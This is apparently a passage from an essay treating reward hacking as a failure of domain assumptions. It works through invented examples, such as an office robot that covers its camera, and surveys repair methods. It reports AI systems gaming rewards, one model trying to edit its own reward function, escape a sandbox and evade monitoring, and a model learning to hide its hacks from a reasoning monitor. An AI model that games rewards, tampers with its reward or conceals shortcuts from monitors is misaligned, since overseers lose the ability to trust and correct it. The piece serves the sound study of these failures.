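The criterion makes the diagnosis nontrivial by excluding the catch-all sentence about everything people want. It also groups the Lego case with the covered-lens case, although the robot's height measurement was accurate. A false domain assumption can therefore explain reward hacking even when the measurement is accurate, but it doesn't explain every case.

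### Where the criterion needs repair

The handbrake's designers assumed that engine speed rises if and only if the driver wants to start. This is plainly a domain assumption, because the driver's wish is part of the environment, like the slope and the air conditioner. But the criterion as worded would exclude it, since someone might refute it by asking a driver, "Did you want to start just then?" The criterion should exclude only questions about what the *system* should achieve. The designers therefore have to state the requirement R first, including any wishes it mentions. A sentence is then a domain assumption if observation could refute it while R stays the same.

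This version also covers an owner who has already written down the values 1, 1.5 and 3. Those values settle whether more clean rooms are always better, and we can compare 3 with 2.5 without looking at the house. The mismatch is between the reward function and R, and no fact about the house would remove it.

Some weights depend on facts as well as value judgments. In Pan and colleagues' traffic example, the penalty for acceleration stands for carbon emissions. Setting its weight requires measuring how much carbon acceleration produces and having people decide how many minutes of travel a kilogram of carbon is worth. Because both go into a single number, an error in either can go unnoticed. For the glucose controller, whether a domain assumption was false depends on the requirement R. If R is the lowest total cost, prices and doses show that "the safest treatment is the cheapest" is a false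 domain assumption. If R is the lowest medical risk, no domain assumption was false.

A more serious difficulty is that designers may know their weights are wrong and believe it doesn't matter. *Expectation Alignment* (2024) traces misspecified rewards partly to users' incorrect beliefs about the agent. Suppose the designers of the cleaning robot knew that the kitchen mattered most, but thought the battery would last for all three rooms. If it had, equal rewards would have been harmless, so their mistake was about how long the battery lasts, which observation can settle. A defender could explain any wrong weight the same way, by saying the designers assumed that the trade-off would never arise.

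A sentence that passes the criterion counts as an assumption only if the designers also relied on it to get from the reward to something they already wanted. If they never thought about passengers' comfort, they did not assume that fast journeys are comfortable, and R was incomplete. OpenAI's statement about the score is good evidence of reliance. Without such a record, an engineer can ask the designers what they expected or look at how they chose the numbers.

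The driving rewards are the hardest to defend in this way. Designers who adjusted their rewards while watching a system learn to drive presumably saw it crash, so they can hardly have assumed that crashes would never happen. More likely, nobody had worked out what the rewards implied about a crash. Knox and colleagues' comparison with a parked car would have revealed this, and it requires only the reward function, two imagined journeys and someone to judge which is better.

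## Assumptions that training itself makes false

Observation can refute a domain assumption, but some assumptions that hold up well before training fail afterwards, because the trained system does things that nobody in its environment did before.

The assumptions behind the A320's brakes at Warsaw were false from the start, and the braking computer did not cause the rain or the tailwind. In the office robot example, the assumption that the floor is clean whenever the program detects no dirt starts out true. Nobody covers the cameras in an office with an ordinary vacuum cleaner, so an engineer could compare the images with the floor for a year and find no exceptions. The assumption becomes false only when a robot learns to cover the lens.

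Anthropic encountered both kinds of false assumption in 2026, according to *Anthropic detuvo el entrenamiento de su nueva IA por una sencilla razón* (2026), an article on the Spanish technology site Xataka. In February, a model called Mythos Preview exploited a reward meant to encourage honesty by piling up warnings and caveats, which it had learned raised its score. Caveats were presumably a fair sign of an honest answer until training rewarded them. Anthropic went back to a version of the model saved three days earlier and changed the training environment. In April it stopped all changes to its production training environments for about a month and found that more than 10% of the environments had some problem. A badly configured environment is more like the wet runway, since the fault exists before any model exploits it.

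### A forecast about an unknown machine

Jackson's rule is that domain assumptions (D) describe the world with the machine in operation, and in principle this covers the office robot. Jackson notes that if people forecast that world wrongly, their assumptions eventually prove false.

*POTs* (Kulynych, Troncoso and colleagues, 2018), a paper on the harms of systems that optimize, uses the scheme but departs from this rule by defining domain assumptions as descriptions of the world before the machine arrives. On that definition, "if the program detects no dirt, the floor is clean" remains a correct domain assumption even while a cloth hangs over the lens. But it is then useless in a satisfaction argument, which has to show what happens once the machine is running. The paper also mentions that heavy use of navigation apps such as Waze can worsen congestion for all drivers. A designer who relied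 on last year's traffic figures for the side streets would be using a description that the app itself makes outdated.

For ordinary software, the forecast is manageable because the specification (S) comes before the program. The turnstile's designers knew roughly what their machine would do, so they could ask how visitors would behave around it. With training, the designers choose a reward function r because they believe the domain assumptions D, but whether D is true depends on the policy, which training finds only afterwards.

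A reasonable requirement is that D be true under every policy that training might plausibly produce from r. Requiring D to be true only of the behaviour people have seen so far is too weak, because the office example passes that test. Requiring D to be true whatever the machine does would be safe, but hardly any assumption about a camera would pass if the robot has an arm.

This demand is still hard to meet, but designers can concentrate on policies that earn at least as much as the one they want. In the office example, cleaning the floor has a return of 80. A clumsy robot that sometimes knocks the camera out of focus also makes D false, but training is unlikely to favour it if it earns less than 80. Covering the lens earns 99, so designers have to consider it. A better understanding of which habits training favours would help, and Apollo Research proposes measuring this with its Trait Selection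 Decomposition.

It was always possible to cover the lens, so the assumption about the camera was never true of everything that could happen. It was true of what did happen until the robot learned to cover the lens. The designers had evidence only about what did happen, but their argument needed the assumption to hold for everything that could happen, or at least for whatever behavior training might find.

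### A definition based on correlation

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) use this difference between before and after to define reward hacking. They argue that designers who write a reward function usually imagine some typical behaviour and choose a reward that tracks their aim under that behaviour. So the definition compares the trained policy with a reference policy, such as a model of ordinary human driving. It has two parts:

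- A proxy reward is a *correlated proxy* if it has a positive correlation, ρ, with the true reward over the states and actions that occur under the reference policy.
- Reward hacking occurs if a policy optimized for such a proxy has a lower true return than the reference policy.

The correlation condition excludes rewards that were never reasonable. If designers rewarded the exact opposite of what they wanted, training would make things worse, but nobody would say the system had hacked a good proxy. The comparison of returns sets a threshold, so a mediocre policy that still does better than the reference policy doesn't count as hacking.

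For the office robot, suppose the reference policy is that of an older robot with a fixed program. The following invented figures describe 100 typical steps of its work:

| | Floor clean | Floor dirty |
|---|---|---|
| **No dirt detected (reward 1)** | 60 | 5 |
| **Dirt detected (reward 0)** | 5 | 30 |

The program sometimes mistakes a shadow for dirt and sometimes misses dirt under a desk. On one of the five steps in the top right-hand cell, a cloth had slipped over the lens. The older robot earns a reward on 65 steps, and the floor is clean on 65 steps. For two yes-or-no quantities, the correlation is:

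ρ = (60 × 30 − 5 × 5) / √(65 × 35 × 65 × 35) = 1775 / 2275 ≈ 0.78

Many designers would be happy with such a strong correlation. They then train a new robot on the same reward, and it covers its lens after one step. Its proxy return is 99 and its true return is 0. Since 0 is less than 65, this is reward hacking. If training had found the cleaning policy instead, both returns would have been 80, and the same proxy would have worked.

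The slip barely lowered the correlation. If the cloth had never slipped, the program would have detected the dirt on that step too, and ρ would have been 0.80 instead of 0.78. A situation that is rare in the reference policy's behaviour hardly affects the correlation, even if it matters most after training. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* points out that the correlation doesn't constrain the true reward at all in situations the reference policy never reaches.

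Laidlaw and colleagues tested the definition in five settings where the proxy and true rewards were correlated under the reference policy. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, and the numbers are comparable only within a row.

| Setting | Reference policy | Trained on the proxy | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −0.93 |
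| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −2.65 |
| Blood glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −43.4 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 8.54 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | Not tested |

The traffic proxy is again average speed. It is a fair guide to journey times under ordinary driving because human drivers, unlike the trained cars, hardly ever stop on a ramp indefinitely. For blood glucose, the true reward here is the patient's health and the proxy favours spending less on insulin, whereas Pan and colleagues used cost as the true reward and health as the proxy. The tomato world, which Çağatan and Zhao also used, most resembles the office robot.

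The satisfaction argument works only if the domain assumption "if the program detects no dirt, the floor is clean" holds without exception, and the older robot already had five exceptions. The correlation of 0.78 is therefore better understood as the designers' evidence for the assumption than as the assumption itself. The definition then covers cases in which the evidence was good for the old behaviour but did not carry over to the new behaviour.

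The result also depends on the choice of reference policy. A trained robot that keeps the floor clean for 40 steps counts as hacking if the older robot managed 65, but not if it managed only 20. The definition also applies regardless of why the correlation broke down, which can happen without anyone having believed something false about the world. The pandemic proxy, for example, leaves out political costs, and people have to decide how much those matter.

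### Overoptimized reward models

When a language model is trained on human feedback, a good reward model's scores correlate with the true reward for responses like those people judged, which the starting model wrote. Training then moves the language model towards responses that the starting model would hardly ever write, and the correlation may not hold for those.

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured what happens next in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023). Human judgments are expensive, so they let a large reward model stand in for people. It labelled responses, smaller reward models learned from the labels, and the researchers optimized against the smaller ones. As they did so, the large model's score rose at first and then fell, even though the smaller model's score kept rising. One of their methods was best-of-n, which generates n responses and keeps the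 one with the highest score. For this method, the gain in the large model's score roughly followed

d(α − βd)

Here d is the square root of the KL distance from the starting model, and α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. With the invented values α = 2 and β = 0.5, the gain peaks at 2 when d = 2 and falls back to zero at d = 4.

Harder optimization can make responses worse even when the reward model doesn't change. Suppose, as a toy example, that the reward model correctly scores 99% of possible responses, none of them above 8, but gives a 9 to the remaining 1%, which are nonsense. Best-of-n sampling then selects nonsense whenever at least one of the n responses is nonsense, which becomes more likely as n grows.

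| Responses generated | Chance that the chosen one is nonsense |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 63% |

At first, generating more responses mostly helps, because the best of ten sensible responses is usually better than a single one. But as we generate many more, the highest-scoring response is usually nonsense. Searching harder for a high score is enough to change the assumption "the response we choose is a good one" from nearly always true to usually false.

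The language-model row in the results of Laidlaw and colleagues comes from a later experiment with the same set-up, in which a large reward model stands in for the true reward and a small one is the proxy. Training on the small one alone lowered the language model's score on the large one from 16.37 to 9.16. They didn't train a language model on the large one because they found that a model could hack it too with enough optimization. The large reward model was a good stand-in for human judgment only as long as nobody optimized against it. Such experiments are also limited because a fall in the large model's score is only a proxy for a fall in quality.

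Training on checkers can show a similar pattern. In the experiment with train puzzles, the rewards from the simple checker and the stricter one had not yet diverged at step 100, so an engineer who compared them then would have found no reason to worry.

### Controllers that break their own assumptions

Computer scientists had already run into this problem without any learning. In reactive synthesis, an engineer writes down an assumption about the environment and a guarantee that the system should give. A tool then constructs a controller that makes the following formula true:

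assumption → guarantee

*How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) uses the story of a football coach to show what can go wrong. The coach promises the team's owners a win, on the reasonable assumption that no player gets injured during the match. The coach can keep this promise by working hard to win, or by injuring a player in the last few minutes, which makes the assumption false and so releases the coach from the promise.

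Their technical example is a system that receives requests and should grant each one at the next step. The engineer assumes that requests keep coming forever and that none is repeated before the system has granted the last one. If the system never grants anything, the environment must either repeat a request too soon or stop sending them after the first, and either breaks the assumption. The formula is then true even though the system has granted nothing, because it requires grants only when the assumption holds.

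Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019), in *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*, report that synthesis tools regularly produce such controllers. Their example is a robot in a maze with three columns and two rows, where the only way between the rows is through the middle column. The robot has to keep returning to the upper left and lower right corners. Another robot may get in its way, so the engineer assumes that the other robot keeps returning to the lower left and upper right corners, and so can't block the middle forever.

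In the intended solution, the two robots take turns in the middle. An existing tool, slugs, instead found a solution in which the controlled robot moves into the lower left corner once the other robot has gone up, and stays there. The other robot can then never return to that corner, which makes the assumption false, so the controlled robot no longer has to visit any corners.

Majumdar and colleagues therefore add a condition called non-conflictingness, which requires that at every point the environment still has some way to make the assumption true. Their algorithm finds the solution in which the robots take turns, and its running time grows with problem size at the same rate as the usual method's. They also note that nobody can check the condition from a single run, because it concerns what the other robot could still do. A return scores a single run, so a reward function probably can't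 express this condition exactly either.

The office robot ends up in the same position as these controllers. The program detects no dirt, but the assumption (D) that this means the floor is clean is false, and so is the requirement (R) that the floor be clean. "If D and S are true, then R is true" still holds, because D is false. A synthesis tool receives the assumption as part of its formula, so a controller can satisfy the formula just by making the assumption false. But the robot's reward function doesn't contain the assumption, so making it false benefits the robot only if that increases its reward.

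### Blaming the assumption or the specification

Although the robot made D false, S may be at fault, because relative consistency requires every response that S permits to be compatible with D.

The designers of the office robot never wrote a specification, but suppose they had specified that the program detects no dirt from step 21 on (S). Their domain assumptions (D) are that the floor starts dirty, that it stays dirty until the robot vacuums it, and that if the program detects no dirt, the floor is clean. A robot can satisfy S by vacuuming for 20 steps, or by doing nothing until step 20 and then covering the lens. D rules out the second behaviour because the floor would have to be both dirty, since the robot never vacuumed it, and clean, since the program detects no dirt. S permits this behaviour, so S is not relatively consistent with D.

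The designers could keep D and add a rule to S that the robot must never put anything in front of the camera. Or they could correct D to read "if the program detects no dirt *and nothing covers the lens*, the floor is clean". The old S would then no longer guarantee a clean floor, so they would have to add the same rule to it. Once the robot follows that rule, and as long as nobody else covers the lens, the original D is true again.

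So it makes more sense to blame S when the machine itself makes the assumption false and people can describe the behaviour responsible at the machine's interface. Jackson's definition supports this, because a domain assumption is supposed to be true however the machine behaves. A sentence that the robot can make false by moving its arm once should never have been in D without a qualification. Research on synthesis has a matching condition, which Bloem and colleagues call assumption compatibility. It requires that the environment be able to make the assumption true whatever the system does, and they consider it rather strong.

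The reward model is a harder case. Nobody can list, from the text alone, all the responses that would get an undeserved high score, so no one can write a specification that excludes them. The designers have to assume that any response the reward model scores highly is good, and training produces exceptions. I think the domain assumption is more to blame here, though a purist could still argue that "write whatever scores highest" was a bad specification.

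For a trained system, the condition has to cover policies instead of permitted responses, so that no policy training is likely to produce from r makes D false. Gunter and colleagues could ask a buyer to check relative consistency because the buyer had S in writing. To check the condition for a trained system, designers of a reward function would need to know which policies training will produce.

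### Tampering with the reward

Covering the lens changes the input to the reward function, and a more capable robot might change the function itself. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, treat both as kinds of reward tampering. *REALab* (2020), a simulation platform from DeepMind, is based on the observation that standard reinforcement learning assumes secure feedback, meaning that the agent can't corrupt the process that produces its reward. Few designers would think to write down such a basic domain assumption.

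Suppose the office robot can reach the computer that calculates its reward and change the function to output 1,000 at every step. Getting there and making the change takes five steps. If training uses the changed function, the return is 95,000, compared with 99 for covering the lens and 80 for cleaning.

The designers could deal with the cloth by subtracting 200 points whenever something covers the lens, if they had a sensor for that. This penalty is much less reliable against a robot that can edit the reward function, because the edit can also delete the penalty. A second camera doesn't help either, since the edited function no longer uses any camera. In the other cases, the designers had a false belief about what their signal meant, but here the training procedure doesn't receive the number that their reward function would have given.

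There is some evidence that trained models attempt this. The small Qwen model that overwrote the function running its tests came close. Xataka reports that Anthropic also deliberately trained a large model in 80 environments that had previously allowed some form of reward hacking, then put it in more demanding simulations. The model tried to modify its own reward function, break out of a simulated sandbox and evade monitoring. Anthropic's production models did none of this in the same tests.

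The experiment shows that training on enough flawed environments can produce a model that tampers, but it doesn't show that ordinary training does. It is probably the experiment by Richard Qi and colleagues that Astral Codex Ten describes, in which the model misbehaved when it could see a grader and refused when it couldn't. If so, the tampering may also have depended on the model seeing something that looked like a grader.

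### A penalty on written reasoning

Training can also spoil a signal that nobody meant to use as a reward. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers monitor this text for signs of misconduct. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The run was not part of any production model.

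Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training. But features of its solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. The model failed to mention 11.2% of its hacks at the start of training and 36.4% by the end. In a comparable run in which the grading process no longer had access to the reasoning, the model mentioned hacks about as often at the end as at the start. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to mention fewer of its hacks.

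To see what this does to a monitor, suppose that the number of hacks rose by the same 26%, from 100 to 126.

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks that the reasoning mentions | 89 | 80 |
| Hacks that it doesn't mention | 11 | 46 |
| All hacks | 100 | 126 |

A monitor that caught every hack mentioned in the reasoning would show about a 10% improvement, even though the actual number of hacks had risen by a quarter. A cruder monitor that only counted suspicious words would show a 61% improvement.

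In this case, the people who build the monitor make the false assumption. The model is part of their environment, and they assume that it will write about any shortcut it takes. That was already false for about one hack in nine, and training raised the share to more than one in three, even though nobody changed the monitor. The monitor's builders therefore also need to forecast how other people will train the model.

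*Gemini 4 Argon*, by thezvi, quotes Google's stated policy of avoiding training directly against its monitors or using their output as a training signal. thezvi thinks such pressure has not yet been strong enough in practice to damage monitoring much, but that monitoring is becoming harder for other reasons, possibly including indirect pressure from training.

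## Repairs at each layer

The designers of the office robot that covers its lens could make a repair at any of four layers, and diagnosing the failure is useful only if it helps them choose among these repairs. They could change the reward function (r) by subtracting points whenever the image goes dark, or change the specification (S) by forbidding the robot to touch its camera. They could mount a camera on the ceiling and so rely on a different domain assumption (D). Or they could weaken the requirement (R) and accept a floor that is clean most mornings.

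### A loop for finding and repairing failures

Bennaceur and colleagues propose a procedure for such choices, called REAL (Requirements Engineering for mAchines that Learn - and Fail). The only learned part of their braking system is the network that detects pedestrians, so REAL concerns supervised perception rather than reward. Its results don't show how well it would work against reward hacking, but its steps carry over fairly easily.

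The loop begins with a search for failures, which are runs that violate R. Engineers list the factors that can vary, such as the weather and a pedestrian's size, clothing and direction, and write a grammar for combining them into scenarios. A search program runs the scenarios in a driving simulator and favours those in which the car collides, brakes late or brakes unnecessarily.

Some failures need no repair. Bennaceur and colleagues call a failure valid only if its scenario is physically plausible and within the conditions the car is meant for, and spurious otherwise. In their example, extreme fog is outside those conditions, but the simulator's 50% fog setting is inside them.

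The engineers then group the valid failures and look for an obstacle that explains each group. One obstacle was that a child can be in plain view of the camera but look too small for the network to recognise with confidence. Finally, the engineers choose what to revise:

| What changes | New satisfaction argument | In the braking example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | D, S′ ⊨ R | Retrain the network, or brake gently when it is unsure |
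| Requirement | D, S ⊨ R′ | Promise only graded braking when detection is uncertain |
| Domain assumptions | D′, S ⊨ R | Limit the guarantee to a stated visibility |

"Specification" here is broad enough to include the training data, the network and its thresholds, which Jackson would place inside the machine. The search starts again after each repair, and Bennaceur and colleagues don't guarantee that it ends.

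### What the braking experiment found

The first detector was a small version of YOLOv5, a standard object-detection network, trained on a general collection of photographs. In 25 baseline runs it detected adults and children unreliably. The researchers then varied one or two factors at a time. With weather and clothing fixed, the network's confidence scores for children were never high enough to make the car brake. In 50% fog, with five runs for each type of pedestrian, the network missed every child and sometimes detected adults late.

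| Repair | Result |
|---|---|
| Use a larger network | Accuracy score rose from 0.47 to 0.55, but failures at short distance continued |
| Train on 1,000 labelled examples of children | Collisions in the failing scenarios fell from 100% to 0% in normal weather; successful braking in fog rose from 0% to 100% |
| Train on 50 labelled failures | Confidence rose by less than 5%, and the failures remained |
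| Brake partly at 30% confidence and fully above 85% | Collisions with children fell from 100% to 8% (2 of 25 runs) |
| State limits on visibility, delay and confidence | No measurement |

Bennaceur and colleagues attribute the larger network's remaining failures to its slower processing, which took 7.22 milliseconds per image instead of 5.62. This is unlikely to be the full explanation, because a car at 50 km/h travels only about 2 centimetres in the extra time. The larger network, with adjusted thresholds, also missed fewer children but caused unnecessary braking more often.

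All the repairs with numbers changed S. The last row revised R and D, and revising D carries a risk. If the engineers add "visibility is at least 50 metres" to D, the satisfaction argument may become valid at once without making a child crossing in fog any safer. A driver or a machine must also take on the new task of keeping the car off the road in fog.

The experiment doesn't show that REAL itself made the car safer. An engineer who noticed that the car kept hitting children might have collected more pictures of children without writing down any domain assumptions. Bennaceur and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the framework from that of the techniques, and they didn't compare REAL with an ordinary process. No outside stakeholders took part, although the framework has them decide which failures are acceptable.

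When applied to rewards, the test for spurious failures should be changed to exclude only conditions that the robot can't bring about. Suppose the office robot's designers say that it is meant for offices in which nothing covers the camera. Under the unchanged test, a run with a cloth over the lens counts as spurious, so they discard the very failure that training will find. Unlike the car, which doesn't produce the fog, the robot causes this condition itself by hanging up the cloth.

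### Deriving a reward from a goal tree

If the fault lies in R, or in the translation of R into r, better sensors won't help. The robot that neglected the kitchen had perfect sensors but the wrong weights. In *GO4RES*, Chan, Zilberman and Cheng try to make the translation from R to r systematic with goal trees adapted from van Lamsweerde's work.

Their main example is a rover that learns to park. The engineer writes "park autonomously" at the top of the tree and divides it into smaller goals until a sensor can measure each one. Every branch gets a weight. Each sensor reading runs from 0 to 1, and a program combines the readings into a cost, which training should make as small as possible:

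cost = (1/5.5) × [½ × angle to the lines + ½ × distance to the target]
+ (3/5.5) × [½ × min(0.3 × (1 − LiDAR distance), 1 × (1 − radar distance)) + ½ × bumper pressure]
+ (1/5.5) × time taken
+ (0.5/5.5) × vehicles near the target

LiDAR measures distances with laser light. The four lines stand for parking in the bay (weight 1), avoiding collisions (3), being quick (1), and finding a spot with enough space for disabled parking (0.5). The weights add up to 5.5.

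The tree makes it easy to see why each term is there. An engineer who wants to put more weight on safety can change one number on a branch instead of editing nested code. But the tree doesn't show what that number should be. With these weights, the hardest possible collision adds 0.27 to the cost and the slowest possible parking adds 0.18. Chan and colleagues leave the developer to decide whether that collision is only one and a half times as bad as that delay.

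At the bottom of the tree, each goal about the car park is replaced by a reading from a device. This step always requires a domain assumption, which the method has no place to record. The table lists the missing assumptions, with invented examples of how they could fail.

| Goal | What the cost uses | Unstated assumption | A way it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned with the markings | Angle to lines the side camera detects | The detected lines are the bay's markings | The camera picks out a crack or an old line |
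| Centred in the bay | Distance from GPS position to target | The GPS position is the rover's position | GPS is off by more than the width of the bay |
| Far from surrounding objects | Nearest distance on the LiDAR | The LiDAR detects every nearby object | Fog |
| Far from objects in front | Nearest distance on the radar | The radar detects every object in front | A low kerb |
| No collisions | Pressure on the bumper sensor | Every collision presses the bumper | The rover scrapes a car with its side |
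| Quick parking | Time since the start | The clock starts with the manoeuvre | Someone starts the clock late |
| Enough space for disabled parking | Vehicles the LiDAR counts near the spot | Few vehicles nearby means enough space | A pillar stands beside the bay |

Most of these assumptions are about accuracy, but the one about space would be doubtful even with a perfect LiDAR. The bumper deserves the most attention because a rover that scrapes along a parked car incurs no penalty under "no collisions", and training may favour scraping if it gets the rover into the bay sooner.

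Chan and colleagues report no training results for the rover. They also took a published formula for evolving a spacecraft antenna, drew a goal tree for it, and found that the tree compiles back into the same formula. The antenna example shows that the notation can express a real reward function, but not that engineers who use it write better ones.

### Reweighting a sensor that has failed

Giving the LiDAR a weight of 0.3 is a repair at the wrong layer. Chan and colleagues explain that the weight could reflect lower trust in the sensor when the rover trains in fog. The problem is the false domain assumption that the LiDAR detects nearby objects, but the repair changes a number in r.

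Suppose an object stands in front of the rover at a tenth of the maximum distance, and the radar measures it correctly. The radar's term is then 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. The formula takes the smaller of the two terms:

| LiDAR reading | Weight on LiDAR | LiDAR term | Cost for being close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (correct) | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 0.1 (correct) | 0.3 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| 1 (misses the object) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
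| 1 (misses the object) | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |

Lowering the weight has no effect when fog hides the object from the LiDAR, the case it was meant for, because the weight is then multiplied by zero. When the LiDAR works, the lower weight cuts the cost of being close by more than two thirds, which makes the rover less careful.

An engineer who starts the repair with the false assumption would look for something else that detects objects in fog. The radar does, so the formula could take the larger term instead of the smaller one, and the cost would be 0.9 whenever either sensor detected the object. This relies on the weaker assumption that at least one of the sensors detects it. But the radar covers only the front, so the rover would still need another sensor for its sides, or would have to stay out of the fog.

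### Obstacles for the office robot

Obstacle analysis, which traced the handbrake failure to the air conditioner, also works on a reward. For the office robot, the designers would negate the assumption "if the program detects no dirt, the floor is clean". This assumption fails if the image doesn't show the floor, if something hides the dirt, or if the program misses dirt that is in the image. The designers can then look for particular robot actions that could cause each of these conditions.

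For a robot in training, it makes more sense to ask how much reward the robot gets from each obstacle than how often the obstacle occurs, which is what engineers would ask next about an ordinary machine. The estimates below are invented and use the earlier run of 100 steps, in which cleaning takes 20 steps and gives a return of 80.

| What the robot does | Steps needed | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Hangs a cloth over the lens | 1 | 99 |
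| Turns to face a blank wall | 3 | 97 |
| Switches off the lights | 10 | 90 |
| Pushes the dirt under a rug | 15 | 85 |
| Spreads the dirt too thinly to detect | 30 | 70 |

Four of these do better than cleaning under the reward, so the designers should deal with them before training. Treating a black image as dirty fixes the problems with the cloth and the lights, but not the wall. A camera on the ceiling fixes the wall problem, and also the cloth problem if the robot can't reach that high. Neither repair helps with the rug. Before choosing a repair for the rug, the designers have to find out whether a floor with dirt under it counts as clean, and only the people who want the floor cleaned can answer that.

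The designers might instead reward the robot for each piece of dirt it removes, since covering its camera would then earn it no reward. But *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* repeats a warning by Amodei and colleagues that cleaning robots may create messes to clean them up.

### Measuring the outcome separately

Designers can also check a domain assumption by measuring the outcome without using the signal. In the office example, a person can look at the floor.

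If people label a sample of situations with the true reward, designers can estimate its correlation with the proxy, with a margin of error. The older robot's 100 steps gave a correlation of about 0.78. If those steps were an independent random sample, the standard method (Fisher's transformation) would put the true figure between roughly 0.69 and 0.85, with 95% confidence. A larger sample would narrow the range but still describe only the older robot, so the designers need to inspect the floor again after training. One inspection is enough to catch a robot that covers its lens.

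Designers should keep the inspector's verdicts out of the reward. If the robot earns points for satisfying the inspector, the verdict becomes another reward signal, and the robot may learn to clean only where the inspector looks.

People can't inspect every floor once the robot is in use, but a program can check for signs that an assumption has failed. For example, the designers could stick a small patch of artificial dirt on the robot's front edge, within view of the camera. The program should always detect this patch, and the reward should not count it. If the patch disappears from the image, the camera no longer shows what it should, and the robot can stop and call someone. This check assumes that the floor is visible whenever the patch is, so a robot facing the wall would still pass.

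### Staying close to behaviour that people have checked

If a signal was reliable for an older system, designers can train the new one not to stray too far from what the older one did. Laidlaw and colleagues, whose definition of reward hacking compares a trained policy with a reference policy, proposed a method of this kind called ORPO (occupancy-regularized policy optimization). It maximises

expected proxy reward − λ√χ²

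Here χ² measures how differently the two policies divide their time among situations and actions. It is calculated by squaring the new policy's share of time in each situation-action pair, dividing by the reference policy's share, summing over all pairs and subtracting 1. The weight λ is σ√(1 − ρ²), where σ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward under the reference policy and ρ is the proxy's correlation with the true reward. The penalty for departing from the reference policy therefore grows as the correlation weakens.

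The older office robot's figures give σ ≈ 0.48 and ρ ≈ 0.78, so λ ≈ 0.30. A cloth covered its lens on 1% of steps. The calculation below counts only situations, not actions.

| Policy | Proxy reward per step | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older robot | 0.65 | 0 | 0.65 |
| New robot that cleans | 0.80 | 0.13 | 0.67 |
| New robot that covers its lens | 0.99 | 2.94 | −1.95 |

Covering the lens now has by far the worst score, although the reward function and the camera have not changed. The method has kept the robot in situations where people have some evidence for the domain assumption, but it has not made the assumption true.

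The table also shows a drawback of the penalty. Cleaning beats the older robot by 0.15 before the penalty and by only 0.02 after it, because the formula penalises unfamiliar behaviour whether it is good or bad. The penalty may therefore rule out solutions that nobody has thought of, like AlphaGo's famous move, even when the designer hopes for them.

If the cloth had never slipped over the older robot's lens, the penalty for covering it would be infinite. In practice, a second network has to estimate how familiar each situation is, and its estimates can be poor. In the traffic simulation, the policy ORPO produced still spent about 0.04% of its time in situations the reference policy never reached. Training the second network for longer roughly halved that share.

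### Training against a set of plausible rewards

*Robust Optimization* goes further and trains the policy on a set of possible reward functions instead of maximising the proxy. The set contains every reward function that has a given correlation with the proxy under the reference policy, and the policy is trained to do as well as possible under whichever one gives it the lowest reward. Hadfield-Menell's robot avoided the lava for a similar reason.

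With the proxy rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy, this reduces to maximising

ρJ − √(1 − ρ²) × √(χ² − J²)

where J is the new policy's expected rescaled proxy reward. The result is a guaranteed minimum for how much the policy improves on the reference policy, in standard deviations of the true reward. For the office robot it is about +0.05 if the new robot cleans and −5.6 if it covers its lens. The guarantee holds only if the correlation is right and the new policy never enters a situation that the reference policy avoided.

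The researchers compared this max-min method with ORPO in the five settings that Laidlaw and colleagues used. The table gives average results relative to the reference policy, which scores 0. The numbers are comparable only within a row.

| Setting | True reward, ORPO | True reward, max-min | Worst case, ORPO | Worst case, max-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road traffic | 16.91 | 12.70 | −19,600 | −268 |
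| Pandemic | −1.04 | 1.25 | −5,310,000 | −63 |
| Blood glucose | 6,000 | 6,300 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Watering tomatoes | 6.28 | 4.56 | −1.51 | −1.37 |
| Language model | 8.30 | 5.38 | −1.84 | −0.10 |

Max-min's worst cases were much better than ORPO's in most settings. The enormous negative values come from hypothetical reward functions that nobody is likely to hold, so they are of little use for estimating how much harm to expect. On the true reward, max-min did better than ORPO in two settings and worse in three. But max-min beat the reference policy in all five, while ORPO did worse than the reference policy in the pandemic setting, which counts as reward hacking under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition.

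The choice of ρ matters a great deal. In the traffic simulation, the researchers trained max-min policies with nine values from 0.1 to 0.9, and only those trained with 0.3 and 0.4 beat the reference policy. The researchers chose 0.3 by picking the value with the best worst case, which doesn't require knowing the true reward. This worked there, but guessing a value would probably have produced a policy worse than the one they started from.

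A variant of the method assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known quantities. Designers can then read the worst-case reward to see which quantities a policy neglects. In the pandemic setting, the variant achieved the highest true reward, 3.65. But the designers' list of quantities left out political costs. When the researchers added these to the test, the variant's worst-case reward under such weighted sums fell from 0.65 to −0.17. Robust training protects better against wrong weights than against a missing quantity, so someone still has to ask people what they want.

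### Job descriptions for language-model agents

Developers often give a language-model agent a vague request and some tools. Park (2026), in *Agentic Problem Frames*, applies Jackson's scheme to such agents without changing their training. Park proposes that developers write each agent a job description with five parts: its mission, its workplace, the limits of its authority, the information it needs, and how to check its work.

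One of Park's two examples is a travel assistant whose user writes, "Prepare for my business trip to Busan next week". The request is too vague to be a specification, so the agent adds the company's travel rules and the user's preferences, such as a window seat, to create a temporary specification for this trip. The agent then makes provisional bookings, checks what happened, and stores the confirmed result for the next trip. Park calls this cycle the Act-Verify-Refine loop.

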